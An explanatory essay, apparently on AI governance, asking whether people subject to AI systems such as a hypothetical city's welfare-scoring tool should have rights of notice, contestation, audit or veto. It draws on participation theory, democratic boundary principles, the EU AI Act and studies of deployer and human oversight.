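# Should people subject to an AI system have standing to audit or veto it?

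## What would it mean for people subject to an AI system to audit or veto it?

Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, welfare offices to flag claims, delivery platforms to set drivers' pay, and police forces to scan streets. The organisation that uses a system in its own decisions is the deployer, and the one that builds or supplies it is the developer. The people subject to the system, or affected people, are those it scores, monitors, sorts or decides about, whether or not they use it themselves. The deployer usually also oversees the system, choosing what to test, who sees the results and whether the system stays in use.

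Many lawyers, planners and computer scientists want affected people to have a part in that oversight. In the policy brief *Democratizing AI*, Gilman defines public participation as measures that give the people most likely to feel a system's effects some influence over its design and deployment, including decision-making power. People need standing to have such influence reliably. In court, standing is the right to bring a case. More broadly, it is a recognised entitlement to start a review, challenge or refusal that others must answer. Anyone can write a letter of complaint to a welfare office, but a person has standing only if the office has to respond.

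An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, with evidence that others can check. A veto is the power to prevent or halt the system's use. People can have the power to do one without the other, or have only much weaker powers.

### A city that scores welfare applications

Imagine a city called Wexmoor that receives 10,000 welfare applications a year. Its welfare office, the deployer, buys a scoring tool from a software company, Larkfield Systems, the developer. Larkfield trained the tool on old applications in which caseworkers had found errors or fraud. The tool gives each new application a score from 0 to 100, based on facts such as gaps in the applicant's earnings and recent changes of address. Caseworkers settle an ordinary application within a week. If the score is above 70, they must investigate first: they ask for bank statements, telephone employers and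 sometimes visit the home. This takes about six weeks, during which the applicant receives nothing, and it happens to 2,000 applicants a year. One of them is Nadia Brandt, a cleaner with irregular shifts who has moved house twice since the spring. (Amsterdam built a real system of this kind, Smart Check.)

Brandt is subject to the tool, although she will never see its screen. Her partner is too, if his earnings feed into the score. The caseworkers use the tool but are not subject to it, because it does not score them. They would become subject to it if the office began to rate them by how quickly they cleared flagged applications.

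### From notice to veto

The least Wexmoor could give Brandt is notice, a letter telling her that a tool scored her application. Article 26(11) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell people when such a system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Notice changes nothing by itself, but most other powers depend on it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of AI policy in North Carolina, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out that a benefits claimant there can inspect the case file on appeal, but someone who does not know that AI played a part has little reason to ask about it.

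The next possibility is consultation, a duty to hear people's views but not to follow them. Wexmoor might hold three evening meetings before it switches the tool on. Applicants could object that poor people move house often and that moving is no sign of fraud. The office would have to listen but could then launch the tool unchanged. Consultation can still reveal problems. Gilman describes Joe Clark, an unemployed food worker who struggled to prove his identity on a state benefits website that did not work fully on a smartphone, his only way of getting online. A test with a few people like Clark would probably have exposed the fault. But much depends on whom the office invites. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines documents about a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score reports of child maltreatment. The county wrote that community engagement had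 been a priority and counted six project meetings. The outside stakeholders in its evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no record of the scored families taking part, though the documents show only whose presence the county chose to record, not everyone who attended.

A right to information goes further because Brandt decides what to ask for. It can cover her own case (her data, her score, the main reasons for it) or the system as a whole (its error rates, the contract with Larkfield). Existing laws mostly cover individual cases. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a high-risk system can obtain from the deployer an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Brandt could learn from this why the office picked her out, but not how often the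 tool picks out people like her for no good reason.

To contest a decision is to challenge it and have it reconsidered. Suppose Brandt finds that the office has counted one of her moves twice. Another caseworker corrects the record, reviews her application again and releases her money. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an act that covers public benefits, jobs, housing and credit, provides for roughly this process. People can ask to have false personal data corrected and, after an adverse outcome, can ask for meaningful human review. But the tool has sent Brandt to be investigated without refusing her anything. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a six-week wait is itself an adverse decision. If it is not, she may have nothing to contest until it ends.

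An audit would look at all 10,000 applications. In a participatory audit, affected people help to choose the questions, supply or collect the evidence, or judge the results. Wexmoor's applicants might ask whether the tool is unfair to people who move often. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 flagged applicants had moved at least twice, and caseworkers found errors in 80 of their applications, or 10 per cent. Among the other 1,200, they found errors in 360, or 30 per cent. A gap of that size would suggest that the tool gives too much weight to moving house. To make this comparison, the applicants need the office's records, which notice and consultation would not give them. They also need to know how many errors the tool missed, which even the office doesn't know because nobody investigated the 8,000 applications with low scores. The only way to find out is to check a random sample of them, preferably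 without delaying anyone's payment.

An audit produces a finding but does not by itself oblige the city to act on it, whereas a veto can stop the tool. With a suspensive veto, an elected council of applicants can keep the tool off, by refusing its consent, until the city council has voted. The city council may well overrule the applicants, but it has to do so in public, and the applicants gain some months to collect evidence. A full veto stops the tool permanently, even if the city council disagrees. There are also options in between. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends "pause triggers" alongside audit rights and contestation. In Wexmoor, such a trigger might suspend the tool automatically once fewer than one in five flagged applications turned out to contain an error.

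A stronger power over an AI system need not include the weaker ones. A council of applicants with a full veto but no access to records would be voting without the information it needs, and might do less good than an audit team that can only publish what it finds.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known ranking of such powers is Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which sorts the ways American cities involved poor residents in federal programmes, such as urban renewal, by how far the residents could determine the result. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" the participants. Arnstein calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents may hear, speak and even advise while officials keep the decision. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, count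 as citizen power. Philadelphia's residents reached partnership. They held five of eleven seats on the policy committee of a renewal programme, had more than $20,000 a month for staff and expenses, and could hold back any plan until the city had negotiated their objections with them. Arnstein calls this a veto, but it could only delay a plan, since federal law left the final decision to the city council. The ladder ranks power over programmes, so it doesn't cover an appeal like Brandt's.

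Most AI projects that call themselves participatory fall on the middle rungs. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) coded 80 research papers and found that the typical project consulted people once, usually about the user interface. Eight of the 80 involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model itself, for instance the features it uses. None let them rule out AI as a solution. As Delgado and colleagues acknowledge, this is partly because the sample contained only papers about AI projects; a project that participants had stopped would be unlikely to appear in it. But the 12 researchers and practitioners they interviewed also said that participants could often discuss only how to deploy AI, not whether to deploy it. *The Right to AI* (2025) likewise places users at informing or consultation "at best".

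A newer count, Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), catalogued 131 projects and classed 39 as led by communities and only six as public consultation. It is compatible with the earlier count, despite the different figures, because it includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes the weakest forms of participation by design. Mushkani also warns against reading the catalogue as an estimate of how common each type is. Even in this catalogue, only six projects are participatory audits.

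### Who holds the power, over what, and when

Any of these powers could belong to different holders, and who holds a power affects how useful it is. Brandt can act on her own at once, without anyone's permission, but she knows only her own case and has to pursue it while short of money. An elected representative can compare many cases and bargain. In some countries, the employees of a workplace elect a works council to represent them to their employer. Under codetermination, such representatives have a legal right to share in certain management decisions. The EU's AI Act gives workers' representatives a weaker right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, an employer must inform them and the workers concerned before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Welfare applicants would be harder to organise because they come and go, many would rather not be known as applicants, and it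 is unclear who would be entitled to vote.

A city that finds elections impractical can instead appoint a community advisory board, a standing group of residents, service users or their advocates that advises a deployer or a public authority. The board's power depends on its rules. Pandey and Saxena report that in Oakland, California, the city council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before it approves any surveillance technology. The commission cannot forbid a purchase, however. Arnstein was wary of appointed members, who are easy to outvote when they hold a minority of the seats and answer to no constituency. An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Wexmoor's board would be captured if, say, it relied on the welfare office for its seats and information and came to approve whatever the office proposed.

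A court is independent of the welfare office and can give it orders. But it acts only when someone with legal standing brings a case, and it rules on whether the tool is lawful, a narrower question than whether Wexmoor should have it.

Power over one decision also has different effects from power over the whole system. If Brandt wins her appeal, the tool will still score the next cleaner who has moved twice exactly as it scored her. Five hundred successful appeals might reveal a pattern if somebody collects them. If the city scraps the tool next year, Brandt does not get back the six weeks she spent without income. A person in her position has reason to want both kinds of power, and a city could easily grant one and believe it had dealt with the other.

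A system is also easier to stop before deployment, when there is no contract to break and officials have not committed themselves. Gilman argues that the public can rarely change officials' decisions once they are made. Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn acted at this stage in 2019, when their landlord planned to replace their keys with facial recognition. They had no veto, but they protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. However, there is less evidence to act on this early. Wexmoor's applicants could not have calculated those error rates before caseworkers had investigated anyone. After a year they could, but by then 2,000 people would have waited six weeks each, and the office would have built its routines around the tool.

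### Who may invoke the rules

Existing rules offer much the same things on paper: notice, an explanation and human review. They differ mainly in who can invoke them. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the same document disclaims any enforceable right. As Gaikwad and colleagues put it, the duty runs through the agency's own chain of command. If Wexmoor were in that state and sent no letter, Brandt could not use the document to demand one. In Colorado, where the new duties start in January 2027, she could request human review herself. If the office ignored her, enforcement would be up to the attorney general, because the Colorado General Assembly created no new right for individuals to sue. In the EU, an affected person has the right to an explanation. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can also complain to the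 market surveillance authority, under the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. A neighbour or a charity could therefore complain about Wexmoor's tool without having applied for welfare. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not oblige it to switch the tool off.

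## Does being subject to an AI system give a person a claim to control it?

Nadia Brandt's legal powers over Wexmoor's scoring tool depend on what legislators enacted, and legislators could repeal them. Whether she has a moral claim to such powers, and to which of them, is a separate question. Political philosophers have long debated a more general version of it, called the boundary problem, which asks who is entitled to take part in a given decision. The main arguments start from different facts about her position: the tool affects her, she has to obey the office that uses it, the office could treat her worse whenever it liked, and she knows things about being flagged that the office may not.

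### Whoever a decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Applied to Wexmoor, the argument runs:

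1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it.
2. The decision to score applications, and to investigate those above 70, affects Brandt's interests, since it costs her six weeks without income.
3. So Brandt should have some influence over that decision.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The problem with the first is how many people it covers. In "Enfranchising All-Affected Interests" (2007), Robert Goodin argued that whom a decision affects depends on what the options are. If the welfare office is choosing only between two thresholds, only the applicants seem to have a stake. If it could also spend the software budget on school meals, parents have a stake too. So if the agenda determines who may take part, whoever wrote the agenda has in effect chosen the participants. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision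 might affect. On most matters, nearly everyone in the world would then vote through representatives.

Dahl had already noticed this implication, quoting a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but points out that the principle can then no longer draw a boundary, which was its original purpose. *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (2017) raises a similar doubt about whether such a demanding principle can guide judgements of real cases.

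For AI systems, the worry is that nobody can say neutrally who is affected. Wexmoor's tool affects Brandt and her partner, but also the landlord waiting for their rent, the taxpayers who bear the cost of undetected fraud, and perhaps the applicants whose claims move faster because caseworkers are busy elsewhere. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle* (2020), also list a choice about whether the effect must be actual, probable or merely possible. Brandt has already lost money, an applicant who scored 68 may well lose some next year, and a resident with a steady job might one day. Even Bogiatzis-Gibbons, who wants democratic control of AI and builds on a version of the principle in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), concedes that the affected group is hard to define and can change quickly.

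One reply is to count only the most important interests. Fung and Gray report that the political theorist Mark Warren singles out self-development and self-determination. Six weeks without income plausibly threatens both, while a taxpayer's loss of a few pence threatens neither. Another reply is to give more influence to people with more at stake, so that the 2,000 people the tool flags have more say than the people who pay for it. Both replies require somebody to rank the interests, so neither is neutral. Some cases are still clear even if the boundary is disputed, and with a scoring tool they are unusually easy to identify, because the office's files name all 10,000 applicants. A camera that scans a street produces no such list, and where a system affects everyone, the principle doesn't single anyone out.

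A more damaging objection is that even if we know who is affected, it doesn't follow that they should decide. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of marriage, where rejected suitors may be heartbroken but get no vote on whom someone marries. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), adds a case much closer to AI. Candidates for a university post have a great deal at stake in the appointment, but it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. She argues that being affected bears mainly on how a decision should be made, including whose interests should be considered, rather than on who should make it.

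This seems right about individual hiring decisions, but less clearly right about the rules behind them. A job applicant can have a say in whether screening software may mark people down for employment gaps without appointing herself to the job. Valentini could answer that selectors owe candidates only professional and fair treatment, not a say in the rules. But a candidate who receives an automated rejection cannot tell whether she was treated fairly. If she is entitled to fair treatment, she has a good case for an explanation and for an audit that compares how the software treats different groups.

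Brandt does not yet have a case for a veto. Fung and Gray mention several forms of influence that fall short of a vote, such as a right to speak at a council meeting or a law requiring decision-makers to review the effects on those concerned. Money might also be enough. If Wexmoor paid flagged applicants during the investigation and compensated them for the inconvenience, much of Brandt's complaint about her interests would disappear, even though the office had kept all its power. So the all-affected principle supports a hearing, an explanation and at most an audit. A claim to control needs some further fact about Brandt's relation to the office.

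### Whoever has to obey

The all-subjected principle supports such a claim. In a paper from Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), Goodin and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who criticize the principle, define it roughly as the view that all those who would be subject to a law, and only those, ought to have a vote on enacting it. The principle draws on an idea from Rousseau and Kant that autonomous people give laws to themselves. If Brandt must obey a rule, and if people should obey only rules they have helped to make, then she should have a vote on the rule, which is more than a right to be heard.

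In this principle, "subject" has a narrower sense than in the phrase "people subject to a system", because being scored does not bind a person as a law does. Valentini says subjection could mean either that someone coerces you with threats of sanctions or that someone claims authority to give you commands. Brandt is subject in both senses, since the office orders her to produce bank statements and withholds her money until it has finished. A courier whose app assigns deliveries and can suspend the account probably is too. A passer-by whose face the police compare with a watchlist receives no order unless an officer stops her, so the principle leaves out some of the people with the strongest complaints about AI.

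It is also unclear who is subject to a rule that applies only under certain conditions. Swedish law, for example, requires drivers to wear seat belts. On a narrow reading, the law binds only people who drive, so Swedes who never drive should lose the vote they now have on it. On a wide reading, it binds everyone, because everyone is under the rule "if you drive, wear a belt". Goodin and Arrhenius think the principle comes closest to existing practice if it takes the wide reading within a country's borders. In Wexmoor, the narrow reading would give the vote to the 10,000 applicants. The wide reading would give it to every resident, since all of them live under the rule "if you apply, we will score you", but residents already have a vote for the city council.

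So the principle can easily become an objection to special powers for affected people, because elected governments already represent everyone. The objection has some force. If Wexmoor's council debated the tool in public and approved it, applicants who wanted to overrule the council would need to explain why their votes should count for more than their neighbours'. But the objection does not apply to private deployers, because job applicants and couriers do not elect a company's managers. It is also weak where elected politicians never considered the tool. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that agencies use apparently technical choices to settle political questions. The threshold of 70, for example, determines how many poor people wait six weeks, and an official may have chosen it as a routine matter. Voters cannot hold anyone to account for a tool they have never heard of, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants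 public registers of government systems, like those in Helsinki and Amsterdam.

Elections may do little for a small group, even when voters are well informed. Fung and Gray summarise an argument by the political theorist Anna Stilz that minorities often lack the votes to defend their interests. She uses it to question whether democratic inclusion protects people's most important interests, but it applies just as well to a welfare claimant's vote for the city council.

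Valentini rejects the principle itself. A teacher may decide what goes into an exam without asking the pupils, and a householder may keep an intruder out without giving him a vote. She also doubts that a vote preserves the autonomy of people who are outvoted. If 6,000 applicants voted to keep the tool and 4,000, including Brandt, voted against, it would be odd to tell Brandt that she had imposed the six-week wait on herself. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the principle as a special case of the all-affected one, with subjection as one particularly serious way of being affected. That seems the best use for the principle here, because it explains why Brandt has a better claim than her landlord. The principle could support a collective veto only on the narrow reading, which has an awkward result for Swedes who do not drive.

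### Power that depends on goodwill

Both principles are about decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is about the power to make them. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him or gives an unreasonable order, yet the slave is not free, because he lives well only as long as the master feels like it. Pettit calls this domination. For AI systems, the argument would be:

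1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does.
2. Domination wrongs people even when the powerful party is kind.
3. A deployer that can set, change and interpret a scoring system as it pleases can interfere at will in the lives of those it scores.
4. So those people have a claim to a check on the deployer that does not depend on its goodwill.

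Suppose Wexmoor's welfare office is conscientious, pays promptly and apologises for its mistakes. It could still lower the threshold from 70 to 40 tomorrow and investigate thousands more people. Pettit's argument applies already, because the office has that power, while an argument about effects has little to apply to until the office uses it. Pettit's argument also explains why compensation might not be enough. If the office pays Brandt for her lost weeks but remains free to do the same again or stop paying, she is still at its mercy. Sean Gray, whose view Fung and Gray describe, argues similarly within the all-affected tradition. He wants people's influence to depend on the power relationships that make bad decisions possible, as well as on the decisions.

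The third premise is true of some deployers and false of others. A public office answers to statutes, a council and courts, and if Brandt could really use these, the office would not be acting at will. An employer might say that nobody has to apply for its jobs, and for a software engineer with three offers, being able to leave is a check. Brandt can't check the welfare office this way because he has only one. Fung and Gray cite Karl Marx's observation that whoever has more at stake in a bargain usually has less power in it, and they add that this is often because that person's alternatives are worse.

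On Pettit's account, people must always be able to contest the power they are under effectively, though that power need not rest on everyone's consent. This directly supports a right to contest decisions and a right to an explanation, without which Brandt would not know what to contest. It also supports some outside control, because the office would be just as free to move the threshold after losing an appeal. Somebody outside the office must therefore be able to inspect the whole system and order a change. Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes an authority separate from the executive, modelled on the "control" branch of government in the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen's political thought.

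The authority, however, need not consist of affected people. The argument shows that someone other than the deployer must be able to stop the tool, and that Brandt must be able to get that party to act. It even counts against giving an applicants' council a full veto. Such a council could block a tool that paid most people faster just because some members gained from weak enforcement, and nobody could overrule it. Other applicants would then depend on the council's goodwill. A suspensive veto fits the argument better because it halts the tool but leaves the final decision to a body that must answer to both sides.

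### What affected people know

The remaining argument concerns the quality of oversight rather than anyone's rights. Good oversight requires knowing what harms a system causes and which trade-offs people find acceptable. Affected people have some of this knowledge, and deployers cannot reliably work it out by imagining themselves in those people's position. Some harms are nearly invisible to deployers. For example, someone who never applies for a benefit because she fears a fraud detector will accuse her does not appear in the benefit agency's files. Oversight that excludes affected people will therefore be worse.

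The best test of the middle step concerns preferences. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, ran three online studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, compared a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, they marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought the other group would, claimants for non-claimants and vice versa.

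On average, people answering for themselves would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

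The British study repeated the exercise with 1,462 people, about half of them recipients of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. This time, participants who predicted the other group's answers earned three pence for each prediction within five points of the truth. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants' predictions were off by an average of 0.9, indistinguishable from zero. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had once claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to become one, which weakens the case for relying on an empathetic project team in place of claimants themselves.

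The researchers also told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it made no statistically significant difference to their preferences. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), reports a slight increase in trust. A right to contest decisions may be valuable for reasons other than making people more willing to accept the machine.

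In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, with no human option. Claimants gave errors about the same weight as non-claimants did, which suggests that they don't fear wrongful rejection more than other people do. They gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both. Dong and colleagues infer that claimants may have other priorities, which non-claimants fail to recognise.

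This evidence is limited. The gaps are modest, around five points in a hundred, and the choices were hypothetical. The participants who guessed badly were members of the public, and caseworkers, who meet claimants every day, might do better. The studies also measured what claimants prefer, not whether they can spot a system's faults. It is also hard to derive a veto from these results, because the researchers learned what claimants think by asking them, and a welfare office could do the same with a questionnaire without giving up any power.

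A questionnaire contains only the questions its designers thought of. Dong and colleagues asked about speed and errors because government reports stress them, and ended up suspecting that claimants cared about something else. This is a reason to let affected people choose some of the questions, as in a participatory audit, and to require a deployer to answer them. The argument is hard to extend to a veto, because experiencing a system's faults qualifies a person to report them and to check whether they have been fixed, but not necessarily to shut the system down.

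Critics go further and say that lay people lack the expertise to oversee AI at all. Brandt cannot calibrate a statistical model, but setting the threshold at 70 also means deciding how many honest people should wait six weeks so that the office catches one more error, and nobody can calculate that from the data. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that the public need not guide every technical decision and that lay bodies can hear expert witnesses, provided the experts compete; otherwise the experts end up running the body. There is also some evidence that lay people can help design a system. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff together designed an algorithm for allocating donations. In a test on past data, the algorithm gave organisations in poorer areas with little access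 to food higher priority than human allocators had.

### The "Right to AI"

Mushkani and colleagues claim a "power right" over AI for individuals and communities. They argue that existing rights to an explanation or to contest a decision are mostly individual and apply once a system has produced its output. Under a Right to AI, communities would help set a system's objectives, its use of data and the risks it may run. *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani's 2026 doctoral thesis, turns this into a procedure for cities. It lists six minimum entitlements: notice, participation "as power", intelligible documentation, contestation and recourse, non-extractive data practices, and the representation of differing views. Cities would also have to recommission their systems periodically, and contracts would contain sunset clauses, which end permission to use a system unless someone renews it. Together,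 these measures come close to a collective power to revise or decommission a system.

Mushkani and colleagues give four grounds for the right. Two resemble arguments already discussed: decisions affecting the public need input from the people they affect, and models trained on large datasets tend to miss the values of minorities. A third is that people should be able to form their own views of what is true and valuable, which applies far more to systems that filter news or answer questions than to a fraud score.

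The fourth ground, which is new, is that people should govern AI together because they produce the data it depends on. But the people who produced the data are often not the people subject to the system. Larkfield trained Wexmoor's tool on old applications. Many of those applicants will have found work or moved away, while Brandt may have contributed nothing. If so, the argument would give a claim to those applicants but not to Brandt. Contributing data also seems to support a claim to limit its use, or to share in the proceeds, more than a claim to switch off a welfare tool.

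They also compare AI to infrastructure, which affects many people, is essential to daily life and requires collective management. But the claim that AI requires collective management is close to what they set out to prove. A society can also manage its water supply collectively through a regulator, without giving each neighbourhood a veto.

Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge the fear that local bodies would lack expertise, fragment the rules or act on local prejudices. They answer that central regulators would still set broad standards, and that in fields such as medicine and aviation, specialists would guide the technical parameters while communities shaped the aims. This is sensible, but it gives communities a much weaker right than the name of the top tier in their scheme, "citizen control", suggests. They recommend that local AI councils start as advisory bodies, which may gain the authority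 to make decisions over time.

A collective right also requires a group that can reach a decision. In Mushkani's studies in Montréal, residents who rated pictures of streets agreed more about some plainly visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement. In a later workshop, residents compared images from a generator tuned to local preferences with images from the untuned version. They preferred the tuned version in 700 judgements, preferred the untuned version in 300, and were neutral in the remaining 1,100. The thesis treats such neutrality as information that a city should act on rather than noise. Neutrality also makes the default very important when a group has the power to decommission a tool. An undecided majority of applicants in Wexmoor would leave the tool running if stopping it required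 a vote, but would switch it off if it lapsed unless they voted to renew it.

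## How well do deployers oversee their own systems?

If deployers oversaw their systems well, affected people would have less need for powers of their own, and there is a good case for leaving oversight to deployers. Wexmoor's welfare office holds all 10,000 applications, every score and the result of every investigation. In an afternoon, one of its analysts could compare the tool's error rates for people who move often and for everyone else, while Nadia Brandt would first have to obtain the records. The office also knows how its caseworkers use the scores, and its contract can oblige Larkfield Systems to supply logs and technical help. The office may be liable if the tool breaks the law. A manager who notices a fault in the morning can switch the tool off by lunchtime, without a hearing or a vote. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within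 a day in 2016, after it began to produce racist and antisemitic messages.

The office has its own reason to look for mistakes. Caseworkers found errors in 440 of the 2,000 applications that the tool flagged. The other 1,560 investigations found nothing, so a more accurate tool would save the office money. But when a flag is wrong, the office pays only for the caseworker's hours, while Brandt goes six weeks without income. If the office could catch ten more false claims by making 500 more honest people wait, it might well save money overall. A deployer therefore has a strong motive to find errors that cost it money and a much weaker one to find errors that harm only the people it scores, unless a law, a court or bad publicity makes those errors expensive for it too.

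### Review before launch

A deployer can examine a system before it scores anyone. Wexmoor could run the tool on last year's applications, compare the scores with what caseworkers found, and decide in advance what error rate would make it cancel the launch.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and for deciding on welfare. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not most private employers. Deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm those people might suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can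 complain. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority but don't need its approval. The Act's preamble suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply to standalone systems, such as Wexmoor's tool, from 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards explaining how to comply. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas'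 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, and the third section contains the deployer duties in Articles 26 and 27. The market surveillance authorities got their enforcement powers in August 2026 as planned, but they will have no deployer duties of this kind to enforce for another year.

State audits in New York give some idea of how well government bodies oversee their own systems under little outside pressure. City & State New York (2026) reported that a state audit criticised New York City for leaving parts of its AI oversight voluntary and for relying on agencies to report which tools they used. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of algorithmic tools, which could mean better reporting, more tools or both. Government Technology reported that an earlier audit of four state agencies, including the prison service and the motor vehicle department,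 found that safeguards had not kept pace with deployment. Both audits examined procedures, so they show that agencies could easily have missed a harmful tool, but not how often they did.

### Human oversight in use

Deployers usually rely on a person to check a system's output. Under Article 26, they will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They will also have to follow the developer's instructions, make sure any data they supply are relevant and representative, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they will have to suspend it and inform the developer and the authority.

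These duties depend on somebody noticing a problem. The Act also requires developers to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may press it and when, and who is accountable if nobody does.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. People tend to defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and when they do overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Green argues that requiring human oversight can therefore do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty tool and shifts blame to front-line staff. He wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that their proposed oversight works.

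A more recent experiment supports the first half of this. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of similar quality for 16 occupations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI, or when a simulated AI's recommendations favoured no race. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake. Real recruiters might take more care, but they also have far more applications to get through.

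Evidence from actual caseworkers is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, whose child maltreatment tool Pandey and Saxena examined, a software fault caused the tool to show staff the wrong risk score for some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reconstructed the correct scores and compared them with staff decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Cheng and colleagues (2022) later found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children in the county were referred for investigation, and that staff reduced this gap to 9 points.

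The most likely explanation for the difference is what else the reviewers knew. Allegheny's staff had the caller's allegations and the family's records, so they could form their own view and notice when the score did not fit. Wilson's participants saw candidates who were about equally good, so nothing in the files contradicted the AI. If this is right, human oversight works best against errors that show up in an individual case. A Wexmoor caseworker could spot the double-counted move in Brandt's file, but not a bias against people who move often, because that shows up only across many files. Wexmoor's rules also require a caseworker to investigate a score of 74 even if she thinks it is absurd, so she has the competence that Article 26 requires but not the authority.

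### How often somebody stops a harmful system

The ability to act at once matters only if deployers use it. Perez studied what had stopped harmful systems, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Claude and Codex, language models from rival companies, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had set beforehand, and Perez settled the hardest disagreements. Removing 187 cases in which AI was only incidental left 1,213.

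| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

The 76 private decisions are the closest measure of deployer oversight, although they include withdrawals by developers. Even if deployers had made all 76, they would have stopped only one harmful system in sixteen. Agencies and courts together stopped 99. The definition of a stop is strict and excludes apologies, later repairs and withdrawals after the harm was complete. The 972 systems not counted as stopped therefore include the security robots that a shopping mall took out of service a few days after one ran into a small child.

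In 340 of those 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle, but that 126 cases lacked the necessary technology, such as better hazard detection in a self-driving car, and 506 lacked the necessary legal or institutional authority. Perez's main example is COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, and nobody had set up an institution to review, suspend or withdraw it.

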